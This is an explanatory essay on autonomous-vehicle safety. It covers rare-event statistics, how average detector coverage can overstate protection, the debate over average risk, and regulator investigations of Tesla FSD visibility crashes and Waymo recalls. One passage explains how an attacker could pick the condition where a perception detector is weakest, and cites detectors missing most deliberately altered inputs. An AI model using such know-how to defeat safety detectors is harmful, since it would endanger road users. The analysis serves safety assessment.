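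Suppose one driving example in a million is safety-critical. The corrections from ordinary examples average out to zero, but they vary individually, which adds noise. Liu and Feng prove that, if the corrections are about as large in ordinary examples as in critical ones, using all the data makes the variance of the average a million times as high as counting only the critical examples. To get an equally precise correction from unsorted data, the developer would need a million times as many miles.

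The remedy is to pick out the critical examples, which is difficult. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that it handled well. If a developer used the detector's alarms to choose which recordings to keep, the selection would leave out the cases the detector missed.

A follow-up three years later changed the goal. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, whose team includes both Liu and Feng, argue that proving a car safe in every possible scenario is impractical. They propose proving instead that

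average failure rate over the operating distribution < chosen threshold

and then lowering the threshold step by step. Aviation has such a threshold, at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

This goal is more realistic because it allows failures in some rare situations as long as their total contribution is small. But proving that a car meets it requires a good model of the operating distribution, and developers know least about the rare part of that distribution. He and colleagues present a research programme and don't claim to have proved such a bound for any real car. They discuss tools such as rare-event simulation, which concentrates computing effort on the situations most likely to cause failure.

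### The same storm in many cars

Encounters with many hazards are not independent, although the formula for the chance of at least one encounter assumed they were. A storm, a power cut or a road race can put many cars in the same unfamiliar situation at once. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) calls this problem "correlated activation of edge cases".

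The million cars described earlier meet a condition about 100 times a year. If the condition is an odd piece of cargo on a truck, those encounters are scattered across the country and the year. If it is a rare kind of storm that strikes once in ten years and catches 1,000 cars in one evening, the average is still 100 a year, but no car encounters it in the other nine years, and the company's safety record looks perfect until the storm comes.

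If a storm produces images that the shared classifier misreads and the detector accepts, it causes misses throughout the area. Random hardware faults rarely cluster like this. Such clusters also make failure-free driving weaker evidence of safety. When 1,000 cars drive safely through one storm, they provide much less evidence than 1,000 safe encounters with different storms, although both add the same number of miles to the record.

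Even a detector that works can cause trouble if all the cars raise the alarm at once. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to advise cars that are unsure what to do. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) urges companies to plan for a surge of requests after a power cut, hurricane or earthquake. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 20 assistants, and each request takes two minutes. The assistants can handle 600 requests an hour, so if every car asks at once, they need an hour and forty minutes to answer them all, and the cars still waiting may block roads.

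### How far a fix reaches

Koopman's argument depends on the tail being heavy, which is an empirical question. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides, and in his 2026 essay he still says only that the distribution "might be" too heavy for developers to catch enough rare events. Researchers could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out, but they would need a log of surprises sorted by kind. Waymo's published safety figures compare its crash rates with those of human drivers and don't measure how heavy the tail is.

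The argument also depends on each fix removing only one kind of surprise. Training a model on a fallen ladder might also help it handle a fallen mattress. If each fix in the 100,000-kind world removed 1,000 related kinds, there would be only 100 groups to find, each occurring once per 100 million miles, exactly as in the 100-kind world. If each fix removed 100 kinds, a billion test miles would reveal about 63 percent of the groups, and fixing those would improve the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 2.7 million.

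Training a ResNet-50 image classifier on most of ImageNet-A barely improved its accuracy on the rest, but the best encoders trained on web images now classify most of the set correctly. Broader training seems to generalise much better than training on individual failures. Koopman expects that developers can generalise from observed surprises to whole classes of unusual situations, but he warns that retraining on a known problem sometimes fails to fix even that problem. He suspects this is a weakness of end-to-end systems, in which one network handles most of the processing from camera input to steering.

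A larger fleet also encounters rare inputs sooner. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo needs nearly five years to drive a billion miles, but a fleet five times as large would need less than a year. That fleet would soon encounter every kind of rare input in the world with 100 kinds. In the world with 100,000 kinds, even a million cars together driving 10 billion miles a year would encounter only about a tenth of them in the first year.

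A larger fleet meets surprises sooner but still has to meet just as many. If developers fix each kind perfectly after it first appears, and each fix removes only that kind, a fleet of any size has to meet 100 surprises in one world and 100,000 in the other. Koopman and colleagues suggest acting on near misses and odd situations before similar ones cause harm. This works best for events that the car or its operators notice. If the detector misses a confident classification error that happens to do no harm, the log may contain nothing to prompt a review.

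### The record as fleets grew

Waymo's safety results have not worsened as it has driven more miles. In June 2025, at 96 million miles, it reported 91 percent fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have had. By March 2026, at 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and through June 2026 the figure was 95 percent. Each figure covers all miles driven to date, so the newer miles must have been better than the average. If the human benchmark had stayed the same, the last 175 million miles would have had roughly 97 percent fewer serious crashes.

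This is good evidence against the fear that expanding the fleet would quickly show that the car had only looked safe, but it doesn't settle whether the tail is heavy. In the 100,000-kind world, the rate of surprises per mile stays almost constant as the fleet grows, and only their total number rises. An improving crash rate fits better with fixes that generalise, but it could also come from better sensors or more cautious driving. Most surprises presumably never end in a crash, so crash statistics are a poor guide to how many kinds of surprise there are.

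An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers overall. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo had the higher crash rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). New streets and local habits may partly explain this, but so may chance, since Waymo had driven only 3.2 million miles in Austin even by mid-2025.

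In his 2026 essay, Koopman attributes the growing number of recalls and embarrassing news reports to the expansion, because more cars in more cities meet more unusual situations. This is compatible with Waymo's figures, since a fleet can have more incidents in total but fewer per mile. He thinks the industry is at least a decade away from cars that can handle enough of these situations by themselves, and that robotaxis will need remote assistants until then. A car must therefore detect when it needs help, which Koopman considers far from solved because trained models tend to be overconfident in the least familiar situations.

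## When an average coverage figure overstates protection

A larger fleet encounters more rare inputs, so its detectors miss more dangerous errors even when the coverage figure is correct. Coverage is the share of dangerous errors that the detectors catch, and a fleet that drives a thousand times as far has roughly a thousand times as many dangerous errors and a thousand times as many misses. If engineers measured the share correctly for one car, it is also correct for a million cars that run the same software in the same mix of conditions.

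The number of misses does grow, and the public may care more about that than about the ratio. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) argues that engineers should compare programs hardened against memory errors by their estimated number of failures, not by coverage. Coverage can mislead in the same way for classifiers. If a classifier makes 100 dangerous errors in a month and the detector catches 90, ten are missed. If an update then removes 50 of the errors that the detector used to catch, ten are still missed, but coverage drops from 90 to 80 percent.

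If a coverage figure overstates protection, engineers measured or applied it incorrectly, and the error existed before the fleet grew.

### Weighting conditions by their errors

As an average over driving conditions, a single coverage figure can be written as

average coverage = sum of (share of dangerous errors in each condition × coverage in that condition)

Take a detector that catches 99.5 percent of dangerous errors in ordinary conditions but only 20 percent in one rare condition, say low sun on a wet road. The rare condition causes 2 percent of all dangerous errors. Then

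average coverage = 0.98 × 99.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 97.9%

A test set without the rare condition would show 99.5 percent coverage, so the developer would expect 0.5 percent of dangerous errors to go undetected. The true share is 2.1 percent, about four times as high. Roughly three quarters of those undetected errors come from the rare condition.

The table applies these figures to two of the fleets described earlier, assuming one dangerous error per 100,000 hours and an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

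| Fleet, one year | Dangerous errors | Misses expected at 99.5% | Misses at the true 97.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 test cars | 1.7 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| A million cars | 3,300 | 17 | 70 |

The test fleet would have about one dangerous error in the rare condition every 30 years. The million cars would have 67 a year and miss 53 of them. Fleet size doesn't change how much the average overstates protection, but it determines whether anyone is likely to notice the overstatement and how many people it affects.

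The weights in the formula are easy to get wrong. In *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) analysed systems in which one program does a job and another checks it. They warn against estimating coverage in each condition and then weighting by how often the condition occurs. If low sun on a wet road makes up 0.1 percent of driving, that method gives 99.4 percent instead of 97.9, because it doesn't account for the classifier erring about 20 times as often there. The difference is a covariance term, like the one in joint failure. Its sign is generally unknown, so the method can overestimate or underestimate coverage and doesn't provide a safe bound.

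### Strong averages with weak groups inside them

In medical imaging, a model may do much worse on unrecognised subsets of the data than it does on average. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets, which tended to be uncommon, poorly labelled or hard to tell apart by eye.

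*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Among men with a high body-mass index, a model was 89 percent accurate but had a sensitivity of only 10 percent. Sensitivity, the medical counterpart of coverage, is the share of true cases that a model detects. Accuracy could be high despite the missed cases because only about 7 percent of the group were true cases, a share inferred from the reported numbers. The sensitivity estimate has a margin of ten percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from near zero to 20 percent. Some other groups in the study are less informative because their members all received a negative prediction from the model, which makes low sensitivity almost inevitable.

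A random sample of driving data can miss an important condition by chance. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, started with 1,000 camera frames of urban driving, two of which showed night or low light. A random sample of 200 frames contained neither. Hüger proposes selecting test frames by risk instead. This method picked up both low-light frames, but two frames are far too few to measure performance in those conditions.

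The risk-based selection raised the share of frames with a missed pedestrian in one of the listed risky conditions from 34.0 to 98.5 percent. Most of that increase follows from the selection rule, because 63 percent of the original frames showed none of those conditions and so couldn't count toward that share. The model missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the risk-selected frames (87.3 percent) than in the random ones (95.5 percent). Estimating performance in ordinary driving would require reweighting the results to match how often those conditions naturally occur.

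Even a complete record of operation may lack the information needed to calculate coverage. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. A coarse log would record only that there were four failures. A detailed log would distinguish the misses from the false alarms, but calculating coverage also requires knowing how many decisions called for an alarm. Two misses mean 99.8 percent coverage if 1,000 decisions did, but 80 percent if only ten did. In both cases, the monitor made the right decision more than 99.99 percent of the time. Salako and Muhammad find that coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

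### When the mix of conditions changes

A coverage figure that was correct when measured can be wrong a year later. Hodge and colleagues describe "covariate shift", in which some inputs become more or less frequent while the correct label for each stays the same. A camera may start to blur, its mounting may work loose, or a region may have more fog than the designers expected.

Suppose the company in the example expands to a city where low sun on a wet road is ten times as common. Total dangerous errors rise by only 18 percent, but coverage falls from 97.9 to 86.0 percent, and undetected errors become nearly eight times as frequent.

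This problem is older than machine learning. *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, by Folkesson and Karlsson, describes experiments that injected faults into a microprocessor. The share of errors that escaped detection varied by more than five percentage points depending on the input sequence. For a mechanism with coverage of about 99 percent, five points would be several times the entire undetected share. Popov and Strigini point out that a new environment can, in principle, move coverage to any value from 0 to 100 percent. They consider the extremes unlikely, but object that published coverage estimates usually include no argument about how large the change might be.

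*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes dividing inputs into classes, monitoring how often each class occurs in operation, and updating the estimated risk when the frequencies change. If the risk rises above the agreed limit, developers run more tests in the classes that now matter most. This method can account for changes in how often known conditions occur, but not for a condition that belongs to none of the classes.

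### Errors that do more harm

Coverage counts every dangerous error once, whether it would dent a bumper or kill a pedestrian. Risk assessment normally includes the consequences. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates risk by multiplying three quantities for each scenario and adding up the results:

risk = sum of (exposure × crash probability × severity of the consequences)

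An engineer can weight coverage by expected harm in the same way. If an error in the rare condition does, on average, ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the harm-weighted coverage is 86.0 percent, the same as if the condition were ten times as common. The rare condition then accounts for 97 percent of the harm from undetected errors.

The weights are hard to find. Ferreira and colleagues call the link between perception errors and the safety of the whole vehicle an unsolved problem. The same wrong label may be harmless at walking pace and fatal at 40 miles an hour, and the outcome also depends on the planner, the brakes and the other people on the road. Hüger assigned weights by judgment, giving 0.23 to pedestrians hidden by vehicles, 0.19 to darkness and 0.05 to motion blur. Such weights are reasonable for choosing tests, but a harm-weighted coverage figure would be no more reliable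 than the judgment used to set them.

Crash records could supply better weights, although serious crashes are rare and comparisons are easy to dispute. A report by Impact NYC concluded that Waymo's robotaxis have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a higher rate of crashes that cause serious injury or death. In the newsletter *Changing Lanes* (2026), Andrew Miller rejects that conclusion as wrong. The conclusion also seems to conflict with Waymo's own safety figures, though those compare its cars with human drivers in general.

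### Clusters and untested conditions

Clustering weakens test results just as it weakens a record of failure-free driving. Suppose a detector catches all 1,000 dangerous errors in a test. If the errors were independent, the developer could be 95 percent confident that coverage is above 99.7 percent. But if they came from 20 incidents, each with 50 nearly identical frames, the developer effectively has 20 observations and can be 95 percent confident only that coverage is above about 86 percent.

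Correlated exposure can also make forecasts wrong after deployment. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. An average calculated before the update would not reflect that risk.

Conditions that no one has sampled are harder to deal with, because their coverage is unknown. The cautious assumption is that the detector catches nothing in them. If untested conditions cause a share u of dangerous errors, and coverage elsewhere is 99.5 percent, then

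average coverage is at least (1 − u) × 99.5%

To claim 99 percent on this basis, the developer must show that u is no more than about 0.5 percent. By the rule of three, that requires about 600 independent dangerous errors from representative driving, all in conditions the test covered. At one dangerous error per 100,000 hours, the fleet would need 60 million hours, or 1.8 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. That is more than six times what Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. A worse classifier would produce the errors sooner, but evidence about its errors might not apply to a better one.

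The Bayesian method in *Collective Risk Minimization* is less pessimistic. It estimates the failure probability in a class of inputs as

1 ÷ (2 + number of tests in that class)

An untested class therefore gets an estimated failure rate of one half, whereas an engineer who leaves it out implicitly assumes zero. If that class makes up 0.1 percent of operation, it adds as much to the overall estimated failure rate as the rest of operation would after about 2,000 tests. A few tests in a neglected condition can reduce the estimated risk more than many additional tests in ordinary ones. Someone still has to list the class and estimate its frequency.

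### Natural frequency and an attacker's choice

All the averages so far assume that conditions arise at their natural frequencies. In the example, the rare condition naturally accounts for 2 percent of dangerous errors, but an attacker who knows about it can choose it every time, which reduces coverage to 20 percent. In general, coverage against an informed attacker is the lowest value among the conditions the attacker can arrange, rather than the average weighted by natural frequency.

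Occasional attacks change the overall figure much less. If attacks cause 1 percent of all dangerous errors and always use the rare condition, average coverage falls from 97.9 to 97.1 percent, but the share of dangerous errors that go undetected rises by more than a third. An attacker who can also alter inputs has another way to avoid detection. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues reported that detectors which caught close to 85 percent of unmodified unfamiliar inputs missed up to 99.8 percent of deliberately altered ones.

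A natural failure shows that a blind region exists and that untampered inputs can fall into it, but not that an attacker could find the region, could reproduce the condition on a road, or would want to. A good record on natural inputs is equally weak evidence of security, because ordinary driving seldom includes the inputs an attacker would choose.

### The dispute over average risk

Even when the average coverage figure is correct, safety specialists disagree about whether it is the right basis for judging a system.

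In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) defends averages on statistical grounds. A trained model will always get some inputs wrong, so a single counterexample doesn't show that it is defective, and it should be judged by how often it errs in real use. Wiesbrock imagines a model that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester whose pictures are mostly cats reports 94 percent accuracy, and one whose pictures are mostly dogs reports 86 percent. With Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the model's accuracy is 90.7 percent. On this view, the way to correct a misleading average is to sample critical and ordinary situations in proportion to their frequency.

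In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves conclude that introducing automated cars when they are just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* still insists that "the human driver is the control group" after listing several embarrassing robotaxi failures.

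Koopman and Widen accept that an automated car should be at least as safe on average as a human driver, but say this is not enough. Their main objection is risk transfer, in which total harm falls while a particular group becomes less safe. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The vehicle saves 900 lives overall, yet the public may not accept it.

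They also argue that a favourable average can lead people to credit the wrong technology. Automated cars could have a fatality rate 10 percent below that of the existing fleet only because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The automated driver might then be worse than a person driving the same car. The choice of roads can also distort the comparison. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

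Risk can be concentrated in particular places as well as particular groups. In their paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district is one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, so the count alone doesn't show that robotaxis behave worse there. Showing that would require a rate, such as incidents per emergency call.

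Supporters of averages can reply that the figures can be broken down. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, does this for eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driving. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its account of the study described earlier, gives results by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin.

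Breaking an average down into groups also makes the estimate for each group less certain. The study had only 64 driverless Waymo crashes across the four cities. If 20 independent groups each have a 5 percent chance of looking worse by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. A rule that no group may look worse would therefore reject many safe systems.

A reader of Koopman's newsletter raised the moral objection, asking whether many fewer deaths and injuries would justify worse performance in some rare cases. Koopman replied that the net effect at scale will remain unknown for years, and that society will meanwhile judge robotaxis incident by incident. He conceded that this may not be the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds. Koopman was predicting what the public will accept, so his reply needn't persuade someone who thinks the public is mistaken.

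Koopman makes a stronger argument in his longer essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* He imagines annual road deaths in the United States falling from 40,000 to 10,000, but with every victim a child hit in a school-zone crosswalk by a speeding car that ran a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. He argues that most people would object to this outcome, and that giving children's deaths more weight in a single score would not remove the objection, because enough benefit to others could still outweigh those deaths.

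Koopman proposes separate minimum requirements instead. An automated car would have to match human drivers on average, avoid substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group, and obey the rules of the road. Exceeding one requirement could not make up for failing another. A car that met all three would not need to be perfect before it was deployed. Koopman accepts that this approach may save somewhat fewer lives at first. His main disagreement with Kalra and Groves is over whether that loss is acceptable, which better data alone won't settle.

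The same disagreement applies to detectors. The detector in the example misses as many dangerous errors as one that catches 97.9 percent of them in every condition, so if all errors are equally harmful, a judge who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer either. But three quarters of the example detector's misses affect people on the road in low sun and wet weather. If they are mostly people walking home from work in winter, Koopman and Widen would have grounds to reject that detector.

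Developers can apply both standards. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes "global" criteria for acceptable risk, which apply to the vehicle's operation as a whole, from "scenario-based" ones for particular situations, and includes both in the safety argument. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds, however, that neither the United Nations' Regulation 157 nor the European Union's 2022 rules make clear how developers should deal with concerns beyond net accident statistics. A separate minimum for each condition would expose the weak detector in the example, but only if someone had listed low sun on a wet road as a condition.

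## What deployed vehicle fleets have run into without an attacker

Low sun, the weak condition in the worked example, also figures in a federal investigation. Since October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The suspected fault is in a detector that should warn the driver when the cameras can't see properly. Waymo's recalls add many more incidents from ordinary traffic, although in several of them the cars recognised the hazard but responded wrongly.

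### Tesla's degradation detector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and as part of that change introduced a "degradation detection system". The driver is the independent backup and may well see a stopped car that the cameras miss because of glare, but a driver who trusts the system may not be looking until an alarm sounds.

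The alarm also has to come early. Suppose a car traveling at 60 miles an hour, or 88 feet a second, is 400 feet from a stopped vehicle that its cameras have lost. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 132 feet before braking, and hard braking takes roughly another 170, so the alarm has to sound within about one second. If it takes two seconds, the car would crash, even though a benchmark of the kind described earlier would still count the alarm as a detection. When NHTSA (2026) upgraded the investigation, one of its questions was whether FSD can alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

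### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an inquiry covering about 2.4 million vehicles. It lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of poor visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of vehicles at an estimated 3,203,754. Chakraborty (2026) explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the agency has to carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, but that the analysis is not a finding of a defect.

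In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers led the agency to more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Those additional crashes were misses, if an alarm that comes too late counts as no alarm. The driving software and the detector may have failed for the same reason, since the software depends on the camera images and the detector presumably does too. Glare that hides the car ahead may also hide the signs of glare that the detector looks for. In the covariance formula, this would mean that the same inputs are hard for both.

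NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". A blind region therefore need not be rare. A large fleet matters more for encountering the dangerous combination, in which the glare is strong enough to hide a vehicle, a vehicle is there, the detector raises no alert and the driver doesn't notice in time. A developer could have thousands of hours of glare in its recordings but very few examples of this combination.

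### Tesla's response

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. In March 2026 the agency still had no information on when Tesla had deployed this capability or in which vehicles. Even if the claim is right, it applies only to glare. Fog and dust block light before it reaches the camera, and better processing can recover only part of what is lost.

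Tesla can also point out that it tells drivers to supervise. The company states in a footnote on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA contrasted that footnote with other public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions," which he made in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency asked Tesla whether each statement was accurate.

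In one of the statements, Tesla argued from fleet size, writing that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That is about 206 million miles a day, so the fleet would meet a condition that arises once per 100 million miles about twice daily. But encountering a condition doesn't teach the software to handle it. Someone or something has to notice the failure first, and the nine crashes raise the question of how reliably the cars notice.

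### The questions about the detector

The July letter is unusually detailed about the detector. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise, though Tesla can describe only the ones it has found.

The agency also wants test results for two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust their datasets contain, where Tesla set the thresholds, and how often each component raised correct alarms, raised false alarms or missed degraded inputs. Those counts would be enough to calculate the share of degraded inputs that each component catches. That share would equal diagnostic coverage only if Tesla counted just the inputs on which FSD made a dangerous error.

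Two further requests concern the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Tesla has to describe every change since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, and any effect on missed detections. It also has to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Frequent false alarms annoy drivers and can cause sudden braking, so both changes may have been justified, but a quieter alert is less useful to a driver who has looked away.

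Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The letter contains no conclusion about a defect. Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential, so the counts may never become public.

### Nine misses and an unknown total

Without those counts, nobody outside Tesla can work out the detector's coverage. Suppose that all nine crashes were misses and that there were no others. Coverage then depends entirely on how many dangerous perception failures there were in total:

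| Dangerous failures in poor visibility | Missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 90 | 9 | 90% |
| 900 | 9 | 99% |
| 9,000 | 9 | 99.9% |

Crash records omit cases where the detector works and the driver brakes, as well as many of the detector's misses, because an attentive driver can brake and prevent a crash even when the detector fails.

Nine is probably too low even as a count of crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. But nine crashes may be very few for the distance FSD has driven. In the July letter, the agency also asks for that distance, by month and driving mode.

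### Waymo's recalls, sorted by what failed

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn. They also carry laser scanners and radar, so glare on a camera should matter less. Their recalls since late 2025 involve a wider range of failures, including poor recognition.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars recognised | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | The stopped bus | Set off again too early |
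| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | The water | Slowed but did not stop |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Not the ramp signs in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area | Drove in at speed |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Unclear | Entered and kept driving |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | An officer's directions, at first | Responded wrongly after something blocked the officer from view |

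The flood case is the clearest example of a car responding wrongly to a hazard it had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. A detector of perception errors would not have caught this failure. Waymo restricted driving the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and NHTSA recorded the permanent remedy as still under development.

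Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events on freeways around Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which the company's cars "did not recognize" ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

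The 13 events occurred on three days, and a single closure can affect several cars in succession, so the events may involve only a few distinct road layouts.

Waymo addressed both causes with a software update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

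California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributes the new incidents to unusual circumstances and says none caused a collision or injury. It is unclear from that description whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove in anyway. It is also unclear whether the June update failed on the layouts it was written for or the cars encountered new ones.

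These incidents were not extremely rare. At about 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, or one closed-lane incident per 2 million miles of all driving. The rate per freeway mile was higher. On the same mix of roads, a test programme of 100 cars driving a combined 5 million miles a year would be likely to encounter two or three such incidents a year.

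Accounts of the November recalls differ on the number of vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), gives that figure for June. Rivers gives 4,488 for November, which includes both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The June recall covered only the fifth.

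The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The weakness therefore seems to lie in how the software behaved once the officer was hidden. A human driver would normally assume that the last instruction still applied. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

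### School buses and a fix that may not have worked

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two pieces of software. An older feature moved the car out of the way when it was obstructing a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted other road users' behavior, and after that the software sometimes classified the car as obstructing the school bus it had stopped for.

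The older feature had caused no such trouble before the August release. By then Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles, according to NHTSA, and was adding about two million a week, but none of that driving could have exposed a fault that the new release introduced. The fleet ran into the fault quickly once the release was in wide use. Waymo counts 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles.

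Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district complained that five incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Federal investigators at the NTSB are examining others from 12 and 14 January 2026, the second of which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

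In November 2026 the regulator opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March, and also notes that the total is hidden from the public.

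The fact that most incidents happened after the fix is less informative than it seems, because the fleet kept growing. Waymo drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software in mid-September and the end of the update, and then about 135 million more by June 2026. At a constant rate per mile, the later period would have had about seven times as many incidents. A small majority after the fix would therefore mean that the rate had fallen sharply, while a majority of 90 percent would suggest that the fix had done little. The comparison also depends on school holidays and on when the agency stopped counting.

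In both the bus and freeway cases, Waymo responded within weeks, but similar incidents happened again. This supports Koopman's warning that a fix can fail even on the problem it targets. It is weaker evidence for a heavy tail of rare events, because stopped school buses and roadworks are common.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company later said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

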